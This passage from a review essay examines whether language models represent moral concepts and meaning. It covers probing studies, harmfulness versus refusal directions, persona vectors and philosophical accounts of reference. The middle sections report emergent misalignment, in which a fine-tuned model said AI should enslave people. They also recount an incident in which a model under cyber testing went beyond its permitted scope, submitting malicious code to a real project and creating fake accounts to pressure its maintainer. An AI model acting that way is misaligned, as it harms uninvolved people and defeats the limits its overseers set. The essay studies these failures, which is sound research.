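There is also reason to doubt that the six directions belong to the foundations they are named after. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and validated. The care direction from these scenarios had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the machine-written sentences, and the cosines for all six foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, *different* foundations within the machine-written set had an average cosine of 0.41. The machine-written directions therefore resembled one another, on average, more than any of them resembled its counterpart from the psychologists' scenarios. With only five scenarios per foundation, the recomputed directions are noisy, which lowers the cosines. But the part that all the directions share could alone produce small positive values like these, and without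 figures for mismatched foundations across the two datasets, we can't tell whether it did.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson then trained 15 more probes on dilemmas, one for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. If the model represents a dilemma by combining the two foundations in conflict, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane defined by their directions. Averaged over layers, 9.1% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 3.9% for planes of foundations it did not involve. The directions of dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more similar, with a cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for dilemmas that shared none.

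These differences are consistent but small. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 90% or so as a representation of "moral tension itself", citing the two foundations' roughly equal contributions. A probe that tracked words would explain why both contribute more simply, because a sentence about agony and protocol contains the vocabulary of both care and authority. The remainder could reflect the dilemmas' storytelling style, which Reblitz-Richardson's own clustering analysis points to, or noise from training on 16 pairs. Isolating tension would require comparing the dilemmas with stories in the same style that involve both foundations without a conflict.

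### Do models divide morality as the theory does?

Neither study found the predicted split between foundations that protect individuals and foundations that bind groups. Reblitz-Richardson tested for it by dividing the six foundations into two groups of three in every possible way. There are only ten such splits, so even a perfect match with the theory could not give a p-value below 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the lowest p-value at any layer was 0.40, which is some evidence against a strong split but does not exclude a weak one.

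The two studies seem to disagree about what the models do instead. Yu and colleagues found that care and sanctity are each separate from the other foundations, while fairness, loyalty and authority are close together. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and sanctity most often fall in the same cluster, and suggested that both are about protecting the vulnerable. But Reblitz-Richardson's cosines support Yu and colleagues' description. The table gives each foundation's average cosine with the other five.

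| Foundation | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Liberty | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Care and sanctity are the outliers. Their cosine with each other is also below average at both layers, so they probably end up in one cluster because neither fits elsewhere. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in Reblitz-Richardson's data at both layers, and they are also close together in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models. Fairness is nearer to authority than to care in Reblitz-Richardson's data and in 12 of the 14 models.

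The studies agree despite using different models, texts and measures. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. Post-training cannot be the main cause, since the OLMo models had none. The topics of the sentences may explain more, because breaches of fairness, loyalty and authority tend to involve teams, workplaces and rules, while cruelty and defilement involve bodies and feelings.

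Yu and colleagues cite evidence that the theory's two groups are unstable across cultures, so a model could fail to reproduce those groups and still represent quite accurately how people talk about morality.

### Which ethical theory is the model using?

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used five philosophical theories as categories instead of psychologists' moral foundations: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, and two theories that derive morality from agreement (contractualism and contractarianism). Models reasoned about moral scenarios in four written steps, and another language model divided 100 points among the theories for each step. The highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

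For two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they trained linear probes to predict the split of points from the activation at the end of each step. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual splits are identical:

D = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ)

Here yₖ is the actual share for theory k and ŷₖ the predicted share. The baseline guessed the typical split for each step, so a probe could not beat it just by detecting how far the reasoning had got. The best probes had an error of 0.123 in Llama, against a baseline of 0.159, and 0.137 in Qwen, against 0.165. These improvements of 22% and 17% are modest, and they are hard to interpret because the probe reads the activation after the model has written the step, and the labels come from a model that read the same step. If the step mentions "consequences", both can pick up the word. Huang and colleagues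 kept such words out of their instructions but could not keep them out of the models' answers.

The labels are also questionable. Human annotators' splits had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the labelling model's, but an annotator who gave every theory 20 points would score higher, at 0.89, against a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5. Huang and colleagues report that the top theory most often gets about 35 points.

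They also computed a steering direction from reasoning that stuck to one theory and reasoning that switched. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they stuck to one theory. Steering widened this advantage in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points and erased it in Llama, where it fell from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could explain changes this small.

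### Words, feelings, topics and labels

Each study ruled out something, but none of them computed a text-only floor of the kind Garg recommends.

| Study | Wording | Emotional tone | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Same verb in different contexts; pairs of similar sentences | None | Random sets of verbs |
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Same sentence in two languages | None | Models without sentence training |
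| Yu and colleagues | Same sentence format throughout | Average sentiment of each category | Breaches of convention; Reddit posts |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Matched neutral sentences | Sentiment as one of six comparison concepts | Matched topics; a second set of scenarios |
| Huang and colleagues | Neutral instructions | None | Typical split for each step |

Vocabulary is the hardest of the rival explanations to dismiss. Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which used activations averaged over the whole sentence, were already 94% to 100% accurate at the first layer. At that depth, a token's activation still depends mostly on the token itself, so the average is close to a list of the words in the sentence. High accuracy there is what one would expect if the probes tracked vocabulary. However, probes on the same model before any training were right only 51% of the time, which suggests that a handful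 of recurring words is not enough to identify the answer. Training could simply have given words such as "cruel" and "brutal" similar activations. A suitable baseline would therefore use static word vectors, as Barenholtz did for places, as well as word counts.

Yu and colleagues argue that sentiment and length do not explain their vectors, because the foundations do not all differ from social conventions in the same way. This rules out a single difference in sentiment or length as the explanation for all five vectors, but each vector could still reflect a different one. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, their averages and standard deviations give a rough minimum for how well length or sentiment alone would separate each foundation's scenarios from those about social conventions. The table shows these estimates.

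| Foundation | Average words (conventions: 11.9) | AUROC from length | Average sentiment (conventions: 0.01) | AUROC from sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 14.1 | 0.81 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 12.9 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Loyalty | 14.7 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 13.0 | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Sanctity | 12.6 | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.56 |

Loyalty scenarios differ in length from the control scenarios by under three words, but that is enough to separate the two with an AUROC of about 0.88. The loyalty vector may therefore partly encode length, which could help explain why it did worst on Reddit. The sentiment scores are a poor measure of how upsetting a scenario is, because they come from an automatic, rule-based tool that rated scenarios about disloyalty *positive* on average. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the same gap and names the control that would fill it, emotional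 but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones. The emotional sentences could describe someone grieving for a pet or winning a race.

The sparse features in Yu and colleagues' study seem to track topic in large part. Some fit their assigned moral foundation well, such as a care feature that responded to descriptions of extreme suffering. But an "authority" feature responded to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, a "fairness" feature to the quality of scientific studies, and a "sanctity" feature to text about health and drug metabolism. These three seem to represent subjects that often come up near moral ones, although GPT-5.1 assigned them to moral foundations and human reviewers approved the assignments.

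The labels may also impose the theory's categories. A researcher who sorts sentences into five groups and computes a vector for each will get five vectors, whether or not the model divides morality that way. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by letting an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations alone. The groups scored at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the six foundations and 1 means perfect agreement. The models therefore contain information that can separate the foundations, but they do not organise moral text around them. Yu and colleagues' results therefore do not support theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm, contrary to their claim. The same procedure would find separate directions for burglary, arson and fraud, even if all three were wrong only because of the harm they cause.

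For the Reddit posts, the obvious floor is the AUROC from counting the loyalty words in each post, which needs no language model. Psychologists have published a dictionary of words for each foundation, which Yu and colleagues used for a different purpose. If counting the dictionary's loyalty words gave an AUROC of 0.54, the median loyalty score of 0.56 would recover (0.56 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 4% of the headroom. If it gave 0.50, the vector would recover 12%. Disagreements among the people who labelled the posts would put the true ceiling below 1, so both figures would be somewhat too low.

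### More than a stochastic parrot?

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". They are right if a parrot is a system that only recombines phrases it has seen. Vectors from one-sentence scenarios also work, though weakly, on Reddit posts, and Reblitz-Richardson's directions rank the moral sentence above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of the dilemma pairs. Neither result would occur if the models tracked only exact strings of words.

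Bender and Koller accepted that a network can capture similarity of meaning. A direction that groups "cruel" with "brutal", and scenarios about bullying with posts about bullying, may capture only this similarity, so it is consistent with their view. Othello-GPT's board was a stronger finding because the model had to work out which discs had flipped, which the record of moves leaves out, whereas the words of a sentence usually make it plain whether the sentence is about cruelty.

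A comparable moral test would make the wrongness of an act depend on a fact that no single word reveals. Suppose one text says that the red bike belongs to Ana and the blue bike belongs to Tom, and then that Ana sold the blue bike. A second text swaps the owners and keeps the last sentence. The two texts contain exactly the same words, but Ana sold something that wasn't hers only in the first. If we add two more versions in which she sells the red bike, no weighted sum of word counts can separate the wrong acts from the innocent ones, for the same reason that a linear probe could not find the black discs in Othello-GPT. A classifier that used only word counts would score exactly 0.5, and tone and topic would be the same in all four texts. A probe could still succeed by tracking ownership alone, so it would also have to work, without retraining, on texts about broken promises and betrayed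 secrets built in the same way.

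## Do representations of harm and wrongdoing govern what a model does?

A probe that passed the test with Ana's bike would show that a model had inferred whose property she sold, but the model might not use that information. People use the concept of wrongness to judge others and to decide how to act, so a direction that affects neither a model's judgments nor its actions is weak evidence that the model has the concept. Steering along moral-foundation vectors changed answers to a questionnaire, but often only slightly. A harder test is what a model does when someone asks for help with something harmful, or when the quickest way to finish a task would hurt somebody.

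### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so in most test data the harmful requests are also the refused ones. A direction that separates them from ordinary requests could represent either harmfulness or refusal. The usual method for finding a "refusal direction" has this problem. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses this method, computing a difference-in-means direction from 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones without considering whether the model refused them.

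In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmless requests that an assistant refuses and harmful ones that it answers. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, these cases clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

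Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, so the researchers could not tell the directions apart by refusals alone. They appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

| Direction added to a harmless request | Response to the request | Could it cause harm? |
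|---|---|---|
| None | Usually helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Tends to refuse | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Tends to refuse | Usually still "No" |

The last row is ambiguous, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The middle row is better evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals would not turn "No" into "Certainly". The harmfulness direction changed both the model's stated judgment and its behaviour, which most of the moral probes have not done.

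It is less clear that the direction represents harm in general. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), probes for subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.89 accuracy on test data like their training data, but only 0.60 on other data. Both results would make sense if the model had something closer to a list of forbidden subjects than to a concept of harm, with many narrow detectors for weapons, fraud and so on, all connected to a single way of refusing.

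Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes register a request's harmfulness correctly and still respond wrongly. If this were common, a monitor reading the harmfulness direction should catch many harmful requests that the model answers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that such monitors have no advantage over the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. A monitor placed at the end of the prompt did catch 7.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, but the study attributes this gain to a better reading of the model's decision. For plain requests, a model's internal judgment of harm therefore seems rarely to be much better than its behaviour shows.

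The position of a probe therefore matters. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites the distinction between harmfulness and refusal and aims to probe harmfulness, but it places its probe at the last token of the full prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, predicted from that same position whether seven models would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992. A probe meant to detect harmfulness could score very well there by detecting the coming refusal instead.

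### Apparent harm and actual harm

Base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so a harm probe on a base model is unlikely to be detecting a refusal, but it could be detecting alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this on XSTest, a dataset that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The best classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four model families scored between 0.878 and 0.931. By Garg's measure, the probes closed 55% to 75% of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect score of 1.

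The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when the researchers applied the same probes and classifier to OR-Bench, a set of prompts that other people had written in a different way. The classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840, so the probes closed 8% to 56% of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score. At its default threshold, a probe on a base model would block about a third of the benign requests that sound dangerous. The probes seem to track mostly how harmful a request sounds, and partly what it asks for.

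As with Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, a high score for detecting harm at the first layer suggests that the probe is picking up vocabulary. Only the improvement in later layers could reflect a judgment about the request as a whole. For example, if a probe scored 0.90 at the first layer and 0.94 at a middle layer, the later computation would add only 0.04 to the score, though that is 40% of the gap between the first-layer score and a perfect one.

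Studies disagree about where in a model information about harm appears. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how much each part of a model helps a probe separate harmful from harmless prompts, and how much it raises the probability of refusal words specifically on harmful prompts. Early attention already helped the probe, while the study attributes the refusal to the feed-forward parts, which process each token on its own. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for posts about self-harm worked best 93% to 97% of the way through four models. On one of its two datasets, the self-harm posts that the best probes missed were mostly figurative, about legal cases or news, or full of references to popular culture, so even late in a model, a probe can depend on typical wording.

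### Bad characters

Fine-tuning experiments provide a different kind of evidence that models group wrongs together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave people. Sturgeon and colleagues used this effect, called emergent misalignment, as a comparison. In a control experiment, the training examples contained equally insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a class on security. The model trained on these examples did not show the broad misconduct. The misconduct therefore came from what the original examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not from the insecure code itself.

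Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after this sort of training. The feature that stood out responded most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Making it more active in the original model produced misaligned answers, and making it less active in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

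In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a more general method, called persona vectors. Starting from a description of a trait, such as "evil", they averaged a model's activations over answers it gave when instructed to show the trait, then subtracted the average over answers it gave when instructed to avoid it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made it show the trait, and fine-tuning that brought out the trait also moved the activations along the vector.

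These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe because they concern behaviour the researchers did not train. If a model stored sabotage, cruelty and lying as unrelated, we would not expect training it on one to bring out the others. Something inside the model connects them and affects its behaviour.

A type of character may connect them. Novels, news reports and online arguments often describe people who behave badly in several ways, so reading about someone's cruelty can help a model predict that the same person will lie. A model could learn this pattern without representing what makes either act wrong. To separate a representation of wrongdoing from one of bad character, researchers could write stories in which a decent person betrays a friend and a villain returns a lost wallet. A direction for wrongdoing should respond more to the betrayal, and a direction for bad character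 more to the villain. Researchers would need to control the wording carefully, because the persona directions that Al Zami and colleagues tested as lie detectors responded mostly to how a denial was phrased.

A shared direction for bad character would still be relevant to conduct. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* argues that a chat model's refusals depend on its persona. Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation for emergent misalignment, which they leave for future work. Fine-tuning may change a refusal signal shared across all subjects, while representations of harm stay specific to each category. This could explain why a model starts to comply with many kinds of harmful request, but it less easily explains why the model would volunteer hostile remarks when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

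### How much circumstances count

Whether an act is wrong often depends on its circumstances, so a model with moral concepts should respond to those circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, assembled 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a rule such as "Do not kill". They then changed one aspect of each dilemma where feasible. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

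Nearly all of the 22 assistants tested became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted, most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same way as people.

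Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the effect in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each dilemma i, they subtracted the activation for the original version from the activation for the changed one, giving a difference uᵢ. The steering vector was a weighted average of these differences:

s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the change raised the probability of breaking the rule, or 0 if it did not raise it. A dilemma in which that probability rose from 20% to 35% has a weight of 0.15, and one in which it fell from 30% to 25% has a weight of 0. The researchers added between −5 and 5 times this vector at a single layer and tested the model on 32 held-out dilemmas. Positive multiples strengthened the model's response to the circumstances and negative ones weakened it. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

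A strong enough negative push more than cancelled the effect of the circumstances, making the model's verdicts less favourable to breaking the rule than they had been in the original dilemma. Subtracting five times an average difference might overshoot. But the average gives more weight to dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule, so the vector may partly encode "break the rule" and not only the circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, which would show whether any added detail shifts the answers. The experiment does establish that activations linked to these circumstances affect one model's verdicts, but those verdicts concern imaginary dilemmas that have no consequences for the model.

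### An attack the model called harmful

An incident in July 2026 showed how much a model's conduct can differ from its moral judgments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. In its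 written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as part of the exercise, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces a model's record of its work. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. They then either asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task or let it continue. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When allowed to continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

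Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they rightly find concerning. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while information about who would suffer had stopped none. The model's conduct seems to have depended much more on what it had been told to do than on the harm it could describe.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint. The gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

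In a separate experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and no other model in more than 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually described its tool results as fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5 and several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

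### Missing or outweighed?

One explanation is that Mythos 5 has no working concept of harm. Training could have taught it how to answer questions about harm without affecting how it acts. Another is that it recognizes the harm, but its drive to finish the task is stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) favours something like the second explanation, since it identifies a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of two alignment problems.

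One intermediate possibility is that a model has the concept of harm but does not apply it until someone asks. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model. Similarly, the models that Tang and colleagues studied gathered the contents of a box only when they reached a question about it. Another possibility is that the model gets the facts wrong, since a model that took the maintainer to be simulated would see no victim. Motivated reasoning, the second alignment problem that Anthropic names, would then explain the mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they recorded favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

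Attack rates cannot settle the matter. As a simple model, suppose that

log-odds of attacking = t − km

where t is the push towards finishing the task, m is how strongly the model registers harm, and k is how much that counts. If t is 6 and km is 2, the log-odds are 4 and the model attacks 98.2% of the time. If harm counts for nothing, it attacks 99.8% of the time. In 25 runs, the expected numbers of attacks are 24.6 and 24.9, which nobody could tell apart. Yet in the first case the model registers the harm and the harm counts against attacking.

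Separating the explanations would require measuring activations during the task. Researchers could train one probe for whether the target is real and another for harm, using pairs of questions from outside the task that describe the same act affecting either a real person or a simulated one. They would then apply both probes, without retraining, to the activations just before the attack. Finally, they would add the harm direction to the activations during the task and measure the change in the log-odds of attacking, then compare it with the change from adding random directions and a refusal direction.

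| Explanation | "Real target" probe during the task | Harm probe during the task | Effect of adding the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the target to be simulated | Low | Low | Attack becomes less likely |
| The concept is missing | High | No reliable reading, even on varied questions | No specific effect |
| The model does not apply the concept while acting | High | Low, though it works on questions | Attack becomes less likely |
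| The concept is outweighed | High | High | Attack becomes less likely, perhaps not by enough |

If a harm probe gave a high reading but adding the harm direction to the model's activations didn't change its behavior, the model might have a representation of harm that informs its answers but doesn't influence its actions. A low reading would be harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that the model represents in another form.

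*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) ran part of this test on versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. It trained probes to separate permitted from prohibited actions while the models were judging them, with controls for wording, then applied the probes while the models were choosing what to do. The probes could detect the judgment especially well near the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to respond. In Qwen and Gemma, the signal could be much weaker slightly earlier. This is evidence against the view that those models simply lack the concept. But Zhao and colleagues also found the decision to refuse at the last token, so the most informative cases are those in which the probe classifies an action as prohibited and the model takes it anyway. Running the same test on Mythos 5 would require its activations, which Anthropic controls.

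## Does an internal model of the world amount to meaning?

The definitional claim survives the discovery of Othello-GPT's board, because it allows for any internal structure and denies only that the structure could be meaning. It rests on two premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Training on text alone does not give a model that relation.

Philosophers have attacked both. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the resulting positions by the kind of meaning they attribute to models. Inferential meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as "she bought a car" implying "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects words to the things they stand for. It could come from a model's internal structure or from causes outside the model, such as the people who wrote its training data.

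| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No |
| Relations among words only | Yes | No | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Communicative history | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots are special | Yes | No | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

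Søgaard puts Bender and Koller in the top row but suspects that people who say "syntax only" really hold the view in the row below. Models infer "vehicle" from "car", and they are too small to have memorised every such inference. The remaining dispute is whether to call this ability meaning.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think we should. They reject the premise that meaning is always a relation to something outside language:

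1. Many expressions mean something but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion".
2. The best explanation is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts.
3. The relations among a language model's internal states partly match the relations among human concepts.
4. So the model has part of what makes up meaning.

They use the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, yet people who know the word can recognise each as a stamp because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

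The claim about internal states is empirical. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text carries information about conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. They also insist that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or objective. On this view, the circle in which language models represent the months is a small part of what "March" means to the model.

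The usual reply is that relations among symbols lead only to more symbols. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, since every definition would lead to more unknown characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that it arises again for systems that compute with lists of numbers.

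In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets say the same things about "water" and draw the same inferences, yet they are talking about different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that inferences alone therefore cannot determine reference.

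Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role and say that models lack some of what people have. Their examples, such as imaginary accordions, show that a word can be meaningful without a referent. But the examples are less persuasive about "coconut", because most people would say that a speaker who could never recognise a coconut was missing something important.

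### Meaning from matching structure

Søgaard argues that a model's internal structure can supply reference as well:

1. If models learned only relations among words, nobody could match up the word spaces of two languages without a dictionary.
2. Researchers have matched them up.
3. So models have learned more than relations among words.

The opening step is doubtful because English and German speakers describe the same world, so the relations among their words could match even if each model had learned only those relations. The matches Søgaard cites between language models and vision models are better evidence, because a vision model's data are not words. Søgaard claims only that language models have "weak" referential semantics, which means a match with some other representation of the world rather than a connection with the world itself.

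A match pairs each word i with a thing f(i) so that distances agree:

d(i, j) = d′(f(i), f(j))

Here d is the distance between two words in the model, and d′ is the distance between two things, such as the difference between two colours as people see them. Suppose "red" and "orange" are 1 apart, "orange" and "yellow" 1.5, and "red" and "yellow" 2. If three colours are also 1, 1.5 and 2 apart, only one of the six ways to pair the words with the colours preserves all three distances. If two of the distances were equal, two pairings would work, and if all three were equal, all six would. Large vocabularies are irregular enough that such symmetry may not be a serious obstacle.

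The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. The formula doesn't restrict d′, so we could define "distances" of 1, 1.5 and 2 between a spoon, a shoe and the moon. The three colour words would match those objects as well as they match red, orange and yellow. Søgaard answers that cosine similarity fixes the distances inside the model, and that the relations in a world model are by definition interpretable. But Newman's problem concerns the distances in the world, which cosine similarity doesn't fix. And if a relation is interpretable because people recognise it, people supply the link that the model was supposed to have.

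The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whom Søgaard also cites, gives a better answer. Shea counts a structural match as representation only if the system is sensitive to the relations among its own states, the corresponding relations in the world matter to its task, and the match directly explains its success. The invented distances between a spoon, a shoe and the moon fail the last condition because they explain nothing that a language model does. Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends on our interests. If she is right, the content of a model's states depends on our interests too.

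Othello-GPT shows how demanding Shea's test is. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz plotted the model's probe directions in two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares lay next to each other, but they did not test whether the model uses this layout. They note that Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of the layout in probes trained on random projections of the moves, so some of it may come from the probing method. There is much stronger evidence that the model's representation of each disc's state passes, because editing it changes the model's moves as the rules require.

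### Reference through a linguistic community

Mandelkern and Linzen think that words can refer whatever is going on inside the model. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose that Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states wrongly that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. (Kurt Gödel did.) If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, they say nothing at all. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so what separates him from the ants must be something else:

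1. People can refer to something they have no experience of, if they belong to a community whose use of the word traces back to it.
2. The text that a language model learns from has such a history.
3. If the model belongs to that community, its words refer too.

This removes one common reason for doubt, that language models are trained on bare shapes, because people wrote the training data to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to the community. They suggest that membership may require an intention to use words as other people do, though only in the simple way that a small child intends this. Luke clearly has this intention and the ants clearly don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen consider language models a hard case.

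Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) also applies externalism to AI, but holds that words can get their meaning in several ways.

The argument does not quite contradict Bender and Koller. They ask whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen explain in a footnote that their own question is whether the model's words *bear* it. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke has learned almost nothing about him. A critic could therefore grant that a model's "coconut" refers to coconuts and still say that the model doesn't know what a coconut is.

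It also makes the interpretability findings irrelevant, since Luke's ability to refer to Peano doesn't depend on having an accurate picture of him. Søgaard considers this too permissive, because a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would have the same causal connection to its training data as a good one. Mandelkern and Linzen might reply that such a model is not part of the community, but they would then have to say which abilities membership requires, and some of those may depend on the model's internal states.

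Gubelmann (2024) gives the community an even larger role in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, arguing that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them correctly, and that these norms leave patterns in text that a model can learn. This account predicts that text-trained models can in principle do any linguistic task, which has held up better than Bender and Koller's prediction. But a model could learn a community's norms without being bound by them, just as an anthropologist can learn what makes a wedding vow valid without being bound by one.

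Gubelmann also argues that a model's vectors need no grounding, because nobody has an explanatory reason to treat them as symbols. The Othello experiments provide such a reason, since it is hard to explain why a particular edit makes the model treat a particular move as legal without taking the edited direction to stand for a disc. Gubelmann accepts that decisive evidence of this sort would reopen the question.

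### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière give internal states a more central place. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to refer to something:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. A process of selection gave the state the function of carrying that information.

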